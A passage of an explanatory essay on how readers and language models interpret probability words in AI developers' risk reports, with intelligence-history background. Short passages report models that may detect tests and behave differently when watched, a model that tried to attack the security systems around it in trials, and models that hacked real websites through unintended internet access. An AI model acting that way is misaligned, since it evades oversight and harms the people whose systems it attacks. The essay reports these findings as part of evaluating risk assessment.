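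That last result is so odd that some people probably misunderstood what they were supposed to rate. One statement was that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves and other extremes "will *not* continue to become more frequent". A reader who realized that the authors expected more heat waves might have given the probability of more heat waves, 90% or higher, instead of the probability that the increase would stop. Smithson and colleagues acknowledge that double negatives may explain a good part of their findings.

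Other data support the wider spread for negative words, but not the higher average. In Kucharski's quiz, which presented the phrases without surrounding sentences, the standard deviation was slightly larger for "unlikely" (11.3 points) than for "likely" (10.3), but the median for "unlikely" was further from 50%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz had found the same for most of the pairs they tested in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*. Negative words probably do make readers disagree somewhat more, and complicated sentences probably make this much worse.

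Negative wording in a sentence about AI would therefore increase the spread of readers' interpretations more than it would raise or lower their average. Writers could avoid the worst misreadings by not stacking negatives. For example, they could write "The safeguards will very probably hold" instead of "It is very unlikely that the safeguards will not hold," which invites the same mistake as the sentence about heat waves.

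Negative words may also affect what people do. Positive phrases such as "a small chance" or "some possibility" lead people to think of reasons the event might happen, while negative phrases such as "unlikely" or "quite uncertain" lead them to think of reasons it might not. Psychologists call this property directionality.

Even if everyone translated a phrase into the same number, the choice of phrase could still change their decisions. Teigen and Brun (1999) demonstrate this most clearly in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*. Some participants were told that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would be effective, and others that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Wintle and colleagues report that almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment in the first group, although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

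An AI developer describing a 5% probability faces a similar choice between "It is very unlikely that this model will contribute to a catastrophe" and "There is a small chance that this model will contribute to a catastrophe." If directionality works here as it did with the treatment, "very unlikely" would make readers think of the safeguards and feel that they needn't do anything, while "a small chance" would make them think of how the safeguards could fail. "Very low but not negligible" combines the two directions, and it's hard to guess which part readers would find more persuasive.

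Although "unlikely" can reassure readers, it can also suggest that experts disagree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people in total. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described with a negative term such as "unlikely" than with a positive one such as "a small probability". According to Euronews (2025), people associate "unlikely" with the phrases they use in conversation to disagree with somebody or doubt a claim. Readers of a risk report might similarly take "very unlikely" to mean that the developer's staff disagree, even if they all gave the same estimate.

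The choice of phrase can also affect how people judge a forecast afterwards. When a good outcome occurs, people consider a forecast more correct if it used a positive phrase than if it used an equally probable negative one, as Wintle and colleagues explain, citing Teigen and Brun (2003). If the same is true of bad outcomes, a developer that wrote "a small chance" before an accident would seem more correct than one that wrote "very unlikely", even if both meant the same probability.

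Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found that when an outcome can vary in size, people use "certain" for the lowest values in the range and "possible" for the highest. A reader who sees that 10,000 deaths are "possible" may therefore take the number as the worst case when the writer meant it as a typical one.

### Why don't writers and readers notice?

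People generally prefer words when they give a probability and numbers when they receive one. Mandel and Irwin cite three studies that found this, including Erev and Cohen (1990).

Speakers have several reasons to prefer words to numbers. Words are easier to produce, because the speaker needn't decide between 5% and 8%. Many professionals also believe that their audience can't handle numbers, or worry that people would assume a number had been calculated. Mandel and Irwin, drawing on earlier work by Beyth-Marom, add that a verbal forecast is harder to prove wrong. But listeners need to know how big the chance is to make a decision. A company deciding whether to install a model in a hospital can compare 0.1% with the risks it already accepts, but it can't do much with "very low".

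People usually underestimate how differently others read these words, which makes the mismatch more troublesome. They can think they have understood each other when they haven't. One likely reason is that a familiar word feels clear. A reader who thinks of 5% on seeing "very unlikely" doesn't notice having chosen a number, and so has no reason to wonder whether the writer meant a different one. People also rarely respond to "That's very unlikely" by asking for a percentage, so ordinary conversation seldom corrects the mistake.

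Even one person's interpretation of these phrases can be inconsistent. Kucharski showed every participant one pair of phrases twice, in opposite orders, and asked which conveyed the higher probability. Some participants chose a different phrase the second time. Some also ranked two phrases one way when they compared them directly and the other way when they gave each a number.

Unless someone asks for a number, a safety officer and a regulator can read the same risk report, agree that the danger is "very low", and approve the model without noticing that one of them means a chance of 1 in 10,000 and the other means 1 in 50.

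## Do language models read these words as people do?

Some readers of risk reports are now language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), Claude's review raised the concern that a company that knows how it will test a model may end up shaping the model to pass. thezvi also used a Claude model while editing the commentary, and it pointed out that one of Anthropic's findings was more troubling than the draft acknowledged.

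Models summarise these documents too. A summary marked "AI generated" in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) states that an internal Anthropic model, Model 2, "will not be released publicly due to increased concerns" about misalignment and cybersecurity. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." The summary turned the absence of a plan into a decision and added a reason. After reading the report, thezvi could only list several possible reasons, including that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work. The OECD's monitor appears to work from news articles, so the change may have begun in one of those.

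Probability and risk words can change in the same way. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" when the body of the card described it as "very low". A person could easily make that mistake. Whether models make it more often depends partly on how they interpret the words.

Early studies gave mixed answers. Sileo and Moens asked models only which of two expressions was stronger. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) asked models for numbers in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They found that GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12, though both models are now long out of date.

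### Eleven words and nineteen models

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic published a much wider comparison, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, in August 2026. They tested 19 models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions: "likely", "very likely", "unlikely", "very unlikely", "probable", "improbable", "possible", "impossible", "certain", "almost certain" and "even chance".

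Petridis and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an event described by each expression, as a whole number from 0 to 100. One prompt asked for only the number, and another asked for the number and a short explanation. Both prompts defined 0, 50 and 100 because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. Each model answered each prompt ten times per expression. The researchers then compared the answers with the averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected from studies of people.

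The models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they almost always gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" the obvious values. They differed most from people on "possible", which they put at about 51% on average, against about 37% for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word, as people do. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express doubt, gives people's average for "possible" as 42%, which would shrink the gap from 14 points to 9.

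Apart from the three fixed points, models generally gave the expressions higher probabilities than people did. Figures for pairs of opposites show roughly how much higher. If "unlikely" and "likely" were mirror images, such as 20% and 80%, the two readings would add up to 100. People's averages add up to only 85, and the models' to almost 96. The models therefore read the two words about 5 points higher on average:

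| Pair | People's total | Models' total | Average upward shift per expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

The totals don't show how the shift divides between the two phrases in a pair. But even if "very unlikely" accounted for all 2.7 points in its row, a human reading of 10% would become only about 13%. That difference is small compared with the disagreement among people.

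Negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" may shift more than positive ones. With the number-only prompt, the extra shift averaged 2.1 points, which was borderline statistically significant, and the median was only 0.9. With the explanation prompt, the difference was not significant. Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry "suggestive", but their abstract mentions the upward shift only for negative words, so someone who read only the abstract would probably think positive words didn't shift at all.

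The effect of an upward shift depends on whether the model is the reader or the writer. Suppose people take "unlikely" to mean 20% and a model takes it to mean 25%. When the model reviews a person's report, it interprets the risk as higher than the person meant. When the model drafts a report and writes "unlikely" for a 25% risk, people interpret the risk as 20%. A developer that used the model for both jobs could get a draft that understated the risk to its readers and a review that overstated it, even if the model and the people agreed on the facts.

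Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models and caused some new mistakes. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Another, GPT-5.4 nano, answered 90% for "impossible" in at least one trial. Several of the more capable models became less consistent on "possible" when asked to explain, perhaps because they switched between the word's two common meanings.

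### From a number to a word and back

A model summarising a report may turn a percentage into a word, and another model may later turn the word back into a percentage. To test this round trip, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a random whole number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or phrase that best described it. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number that phrase represented. If 30 became "unlikely" and "unlikely" became 20, the error was 10 points. Each model made 150 round trips.

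Two benchmarks help to interpret the errors. A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average. Even a perfectly consistent model would make errors if it used only a few different answers. With five evenly spaced answers (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90), each answer covers a range 20 points wide. On average, numbers in that range are a quarter of its width from the middle, so the lowest possible average error is 5 points. In general, this minimum is 25 divided by the number of answers.

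| Model | Different answers used | Lowest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models, all of them small, did worse than a model that always answered 50. Mistral 7B's output numbers had no detectable connection with the input numbers. Size seems to matter within families too. The average error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. An organisation that used a small, cheap model to summarise risk reports would therefore run a greater risk of misinterpreting the probability words.

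Some models also chose different words when given the same number more than once. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always repeated its choice, but Gemma 4 8B, a small Google model, used about three different phrases in five attempts. If a model like that summarized the same report twice, it could describe the same risk differently each time.

A small average error can still be serious for a rare event. In a hypothetical example, a risk report gives a 2% chance that somebody will steal a model within a year and a 10% chance that somebody will defeat its safeguards. A language model summarises the report and calls both events "very unlikely". A regulator's staff then use a language model to turn the summary into a table of numbers, and the model enters 10% for both events.

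The figure for the safeguards is unchanged, but the figure for theft is now five times the developer's 2%. The regulator also can't see that the developer thought one event much more probable than the other. Yet the two errors are 0 and 8 points, and their average of 4 is slightly better than GPT-5.5's average in the experiment. Real errors for probabilities near zero may be smaller than the average over the whole scale, but a model with only the summary can't recover the 2%.

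The round trip tests whether a model converts between numbers and words consistently, but not whether it uses the words as people do. A model that called a 60% chance "unlikely" and then translated "unlikely" as 60% would score perfectly and still mislead readers.

### When the model has its own opinion

Petridis and colleagues presented the expressions alone, without claims whose truth might influence how the models interpreted each phrase. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) studied this influence in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*.

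Belem and colleagues began with statements nobody could check, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets," and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Ninety-four people and ten models answered for 14 expressions of uncertainty. Each answer was scored by the share of people's answers that matched it. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 27.6%. Individual people averaged 17.6%, and seven of the ten models did better than that. GPT-4 scored 24.4%.

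The models did well partly because their answers varied less than people's and stayed close to the typical reading. A developer that asked a model how readers would interpret "unlikely" might therefore get a good estimate of the average interpretation but no information about how widely readers differ.

The models did worse when the statements were true or false trivia, such as a claim about the capital of Peru. The question was still what the speaker believed, so the truth of the claim should have made no difference. But the six best models gave answers 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. For "possible", the gap between true and false claims was 49.5 points. People showed the same bias, but it was much smaller.

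ChatGPT made a similar mistake when it wrote headlines. Belem and colleagues gave it two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought a claim was "probable". ChatGPT's headline for the first had scientists "conclude" that human activities are the main driver of climate change, while its headline for the second, which claimed that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, was "Study Suggests Possible Link". Both headlines changed how sure the scientists in the passages were, although ChatGPT was right about the science.

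This would be a serious fault in a summary of a risk report. If a developer wrote that a catastrophe was "possible", a model that rates the catastrophe as very unlikely might report a lower probability than the developer meant, and a model that rates it as more likely might report a higher one. Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment is an unusual case because the claims are about Claude models. If Claude has a view about how dangerous those models are, that view could bias its reading of Anthropic's words. These possibilities are inferences from experiments that used trivia and models from 2024. The effect might be weaker for questions without an agreed answer, or newer models might have largely overcome it.

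In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and choose a probability word to describe each answer, then fitted a number to each word according to how often the answers were right. For GPT-4o on science questions, "very likely" meant about 36%, whereas people read the phrase as 85%.

The 36% figure for "very likely" describes how accurate GPT-4o's forecasts about itself were. If an answer contains just one probability word, the best-fitting number for that word is essentially the share of answers containing it that were correct. The figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o uses "very likely" to mean 36%. Still, a person who read "very likely" beside one of GPT-4o's answers as 85% would have trusted the answer too much. "Likely" came out at zero, probably because there were too few examples to give a sensible figure.

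Developers could train models to use probability words more consistently. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches each level of a model's confidence to a phrase, using a fixed table based on people's average readings of those phrases. A published scale could serve the same purpose in a risk report if the model had the scale and kept to it.

### Wordings nobody has tested

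The August 2026 comparison doesn't include "low risk", "very low risk", or compound phrases such as Anthropic's "very low, but not fully negligible". It also omits comparative phrases, which Petridis and colleagues leave to later work. Anthropic used one in April 2026, when its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models.

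The models also had to answer in whole numbers, which hides differences between probabilities below 1%, much as rounding did in Kucharski's quiz. A model would have had to answer 0 or 1 whether it took "very unlikely" to mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

Finally, no study here used a whole risk report, in which the same word might appear dozens of times, many pages from its definition and caveats. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have several models summarise one report, show some people the original and others a summary, and ask everyone how probable the developer thinks a catastrophe is.

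## What does "cannot rule out" mean?

The phrase "cannot rule out" has at least three uses in AI developers' statements about dangers, and none of them gives a probability. It looks like a probability word close to "unlikely", but developers usually mean something else by it.

The logical use means only that the chance isn't zero. Nobody can rule out that a particular lottery ticket will win, even at odds of one in ten million. The evidential use means the available evidence doesn't exclude something. A doctor who hasn't seen an X-ray can't rule out a broken wrist, whether she thinks a break is probable or improbable. In the procedural use, the speaker announces a decision to act as if something were true because nobody has shown it's false. An airline might ground a type of aircraft after one unexplained fault, and its decision would depend on how bad a crash would be as well as how probable.

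AI developers often combine the evidential and procedural uses. They say that their tests don't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, so they are adding the safeguards that the threshold requires. The statement is equally true whether the chance that it has is 1% or 90%.

### Acting as if a model had crossed a threshold

Anthropic made a decision of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, and it had released all its earlier models under level 2 (ASL-2). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the threshold for ASL-3 concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the main tests, so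 Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and adopted it as "a precautionary measure".

The policy required Anthropic to strengthen its protections if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a slightly stronger reason in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*: "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". "Close enough" suggests more than a logical possibility but doesn't specify a probability.

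Anthropic then added classifiers, separate AI systems that block weapons-related exchanges, and a programme that paid outsiders to find ways past them. To make the model harder to steal, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its computers. It could remove the ASL-3 protections if later tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. But for almost a year, about 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without the biological classifiers, as thezvi notes from Anthropic's August 2026 report.

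OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The company decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent system card*. OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose "a precautionary approach". The safeguards included refusing dangerous requests and flagging suspicious ones for expert review (Fortune, 2025).

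If the evidence put the chance at 40%, a developer could truthfully say either "we do not have definitive evidence that it can" or "we cannot rule out that it can", though the first sounds more reassuring. Both would be true because a developer with mixed evidence lacks proof of danger, as OpenAI did, and also lacks proof of safety, as Anthropic did.

Precautionary wording can also last a long time. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about the reasoning version of GPT-5, and in August 2026 it was still "treating" new versions of its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology and cybersecurity.

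Anthropic's wording changed during 2026. By then it had a threshold called CB-1, for models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In June, Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities, and in July it wrote the same of Claude Opus 5. In September, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities".

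"Treat as having" describes a decision, while "judge that it has" describes a belief. Readers can't tell from the safeguards which one a developer means. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, launched with "almost all biology queries blocked". Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Readers can also easily miss the distinction. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 "meets" CB-1, although the summary of the system card says only that Anthropic treats the model as meeting it.

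On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that early tests of its Astra model showed "strong enough performance that we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, moved tests into isolated environments, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent. It would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

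Twenty-five days later, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". In the meantime, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Anyone who read "cannot rule out" as "probably not" would have been wrong.

### The same words in an intelligence report

American intelligence analysts have used the phrase in that sense. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a declassified summary of the agencies' joint judgements on Iran's nuclear programme, includes a page defining "we cannot rule out" as indicating an "unlikely, improbable, or remote event" whose serious consequences make it worth mentioning.

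The council followed this rule in its judgements. It had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran had not obtained enough material for a nuclear weapon. In the next sentence, it said it could not rule out that Iran had acquired a weapon, or enough material for one, from abroad. These sentences are consistent under the council's definition, because the second means that Iran probably hadn't done so but policymakers needed to keep the possibility in mind.

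The council used "might" and "may" for events whose likelihood it couldn't assess, generally because information was "unavailable, sketchy, or fragmented". These words are much closer to what AI developers mean by "cannot rule out". In the council's vocabulary, OpenAI's August announcement would have been that Astra *might* have Critical capabilities. OpenAI used the same word in September, when it referred to its "earlier assessment that Astra might reach a critical level".

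A former intelligence officer who now works for a regulator could therefore misread "we cannot rule out" in a system card as meaning that the developer thought the capability improbable but serious, when the developer may have had no estimate, or a high one. An AI researcher reading the Iran report could make the opposite mistake and think the analysts had no view.

Even the council's definition of "cannot rule out" is loose. The council's chart ranks seven terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" without numbers, and "cannot rule out" isn't among them. The numerical bands in ODNI's standards came later.

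Explaining the vocabulary didn't prevent a public misunderstanding of the report either. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, describes how public debate focused on the opening judgement, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. People overlooked a footnote that excluded Iran's declared civil uranium enrichment from "nuclear weapons program", even though that enrichment worried the White House most. The misunderstanding came from how the event was defined, which no list of probability words would have fixed.

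### How many tests would rule something out?

Suppose a model fails each trial of a safety test independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually reject any value of p that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate they can't reject, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

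| Trials with no failures | Highest rate not rejected | Approximation (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Three hundred clean trials therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. That figure is an upper limit, while the coin formula from the first section gives an estimate of 1/302, or about 0.3%. The true rate could be much lower. More clean trials would lower the limit but never to zero, and a limit of one in a million would take about three million of them.

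A limit of 1% may also be less comforting than it sounds. If an attacker gets past a safeguard on 1% of attempts and tries 300 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Readers need the number of trials to work out the limit, and developers don't always give it. In its September announcement, OpenAI described a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't give the number of trials in the announcement. The upper limit on Astra's rate would be nearly 6% with 50 trials and 0.3% with 1,000.

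The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers try 30 different tasks ten times each, and the model always does the same thing on the same task. They record 300 clean trials, but only 30 are independent, so the limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

The trials must also resemble real use. OpenAI warned that its figures describe behaviour under test conditions, not normal use. Attackers look for requests that work, whereas the formula in effect assumes that requests are chosen at random. A failure that is very rare among ordinary requests may happen every time somebody uses the right wording.

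An AI model may also detect that it is being tested. A model that misbehaved 10% of the time in real use would still pass any number of trials if it could always detect a test and never misbehaved during one. Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its assessments, but thezvi thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, most of all if the model is dangerous, which is the case the tests are supposed to catch.

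Testers can miss failures too. thezvi points to an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, so someone who checked 300 random runs would have had a 99.4% chance of missing all three incidents.

More trials don't help when a test measures the wrong thing. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model's score fell within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result "inconclusive". The test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models, and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic would have learned little about the model's influence on real people by adding more simulated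 targets.

Someone can sensibly believe that a risk is very low without being able to rule it out. For example, METR (2026) found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. METR relied partly on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research.

### "Possible", "might" and "plausible"

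Many readers probably take "we cannot rule it out" to mean "it's possible" or "it might happen". People typically read both phrases as a probability near 40%, although they are split over "possible". Nobody seems to have tested "cannot rule out", so we can only guess that people read it the same way. If they do, an ordinary reader would assume a much higher probability than a reader who used the National Intelligence Council's definition.

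Readers may infer an even higher probability if they suspect the developer is being tactful, as many people suspected of the doctor who said "possibly" about deafness. People also tend to use "possible" for the highest outcomes in a range, so someone who reads that a model "could possibly" help kill thousands may imagine a worst case and give it a middling probability, when the developer had no probability in mind.

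A headline can also drop "might" altogether. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) correctly reported OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT agent "might raise the risk of bioterror", but left "might" out of the headline.

"Plausible" is just as imprecise. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report describes each of three steps towards a catastrophe with a new biological or chemical weapon as "plausible but unlikely", with estimates ranging from 1 to 20%. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20% per decade.

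Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic calls very large effects from AI that automates nearly all research "at least plausible", where thezvi would have written "definitely". Someone who shares his view and someone who puts the chance at 5% could both agree with "at least plausible".

### Is the phrase empty?

The argument against "cannot rule out" is that it gives readers no information. No finite set of tests brings a probability to zero, so a developer could truthfully write the phrase about every model and every danger.

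Developers don't use "cannot rule out" only in its logical sense, since they don't write it about every model. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, and when it released Opus 4 it ruled out the need for protections stronger than ASL-3. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the level below Critical. In these cases "ruled out" means something like "excluded to the standard our policy requires", which a model can pass or fail.

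How much readers learn from "cannot rule out" depends on how often the tests clear models that are below the threshold. Suppose 10% of new models are above it, and the tests fail to clear 95% of those and 20% of the rest. After a "cannot rule out", the chance that the model is above the threshold is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.18), or about 35%. If the tests failed to clear 90% of the models below the threshold, the chance would rise only from 10% to about 10.5%. The wording is the same in both cases, and readers usually don't know which one applies.

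A good defence of the phrase is that it honestly reports what a test could and couldn't show. A company that waited for proof of danger would release some dangerous models before the proof arrived. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". Developers might act later if they first had to give a confident probability.

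But acting early doesn't require vague wording, which causes problems of its own. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The LessWrong post on warning levels suggests that developers agree in advance on intermediate levels that partial evidence can trigger, so that outsiders can follow decisions made when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Readers would still not know how probable the developer thought it was that the model had crossed it.

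The criticism is therefore right about likelihood and wrong about evidence. A developer can satisfy both sides by reporting the test, the estimate and the decision separately, as in this invented example:

> In 300 attempts at 30 different tasks, the model never completed an attack. It could still succeed on up to about 10% of similar tasks, and skilled attackers may get better results with it than we did. We think it very unlikely (5 to 20%) that the model has reached the threshold. We will apply the stronger safeguards anyway until we finish testing.

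If the developer's staff can't agree on an estimate, the third sentence could give the range of their views, such as "Our estimates run from 5 to 60%." Although that range is wide, readers would learn from it that some of the people who know the model best think it has probably crossed the threshold. If anyone at OpenAI already thought on 7 August that Astra had probably crossed it, readers couldn't have known that from "cannot rule out."

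## What did intelligence agencies gain by giving words fixed ranges?

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent was a senior member of the CIA office that produced the estimate, and his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how he learned that nobody agreed on what this meant. A few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

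Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he began to wonder whether the board had spent months agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what they meant. That worried him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department.

A similar phrase was misunderstood in 1961, when President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Joint Chiefs put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

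The Joint Chiefs had agreed on a number but left it out, and printing it would have prevented the misunderstanding. The analysts on the Yugoslavia estimate had not agreed on a number, and a scale with fixed ranges would have forced them to discover their disagreement before they published.

### A chart of odds

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each. They soon gave this up. The evidence was rarely good enough to support such fine distinctions, and readers wouldn't have noticed them anyway. On their second attempt, they began with five levels of probability and then looked for words to match:

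| Term | Central value | Margin | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

Kent deliberately left "possible" off the chart. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. He also wanted them never to modify it, because "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility" imply odds without specifying them. The National Intelligence Council later used "might" and "may" in much the same way.

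Kent also noticed a problem with low-probability words, one that psychologists studied decades later. A 30% chance of something important is a lot, but an analyst who follows the chart and calls the event "improbable" will probably sound too dismissive. He thought writers could avoid this by adding a few words.

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the chart, some laughed at it, and others fought it. He called the last group "poets" and himself and his allies "mathematicians". One poet accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The poets also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for suggesting that something is fairly probable when the evidence is too thin for "probably". Kent considered this fudging, a way to suggest odds without being responsible for them.

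The poets' better argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses it. Kent admitted he couldn't answer this.

Kent also faced practical obstacles. Nobody was going to correct the head of the CIA for using a phrase in an estimate that broke the rules. Other offices already had their own definitions. Aerial photo interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain". Kent dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate and tried to persuade colleagues one at a time.

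### What analysts already agreed on

Wark's survey, published in the same issue as the article on the chart, tested the poets' claim that such words had no numerical meaning. He asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what odds each of 41 expressions conveyed. Only one of the 303 people rejected numbers for every expression, although people who disliked assigning numbers may have thrown the questionnaire away.

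An expression passed Wark's test if at least 70% of answers were within ten percentage points of the most common one. Sixteen passed, including "almost certainly" (90%), "probably" (75%) and "unlikely" (20%). "Might", "we believe" and "serious possibility" failed. A scale could therefore use words whose meanings were already fairly stable and avoid the ones that had caused the trouble in 1951.

This test is rather lenient for low probabilities. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and one who takes it to mean 30% both count as agreeing with the most common answer, although the second considers the event three times as likely.

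The policy officials also tended to give lower numbers than the analysts. The most common reading of "highly likely" was 90% among analysts and 80% among officials. A difference like this between writers and readers is easy to miss because members of each group may seem to agree when they talk among themselves.

According to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, eventually printed the chart inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976, the DIA also gave percentages for some of its judgements, with a letter from A to C to show the analyst's confidence in the sources.

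The DIA then asked 750 readers what they thought. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. Readers who liked the experiment may have been more likely to reply. The DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all the major judgements in one of its main products, and it continued to use them until at least August 1977.

### The present American and British scales

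The US standards have included the same seven numerical bands since 2015. The Director of National Intelligence approved an amended version of the standards in June 2023, according to the US Intelligence Community, and the bands did not change.

Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick, began in the military's Defence Intelligence organisation in the early 2000s. Analysts across the government now use an updated form, and Defence Intelligence has used it in public updates on the war in Ukraine, according to the UK government. The current version appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

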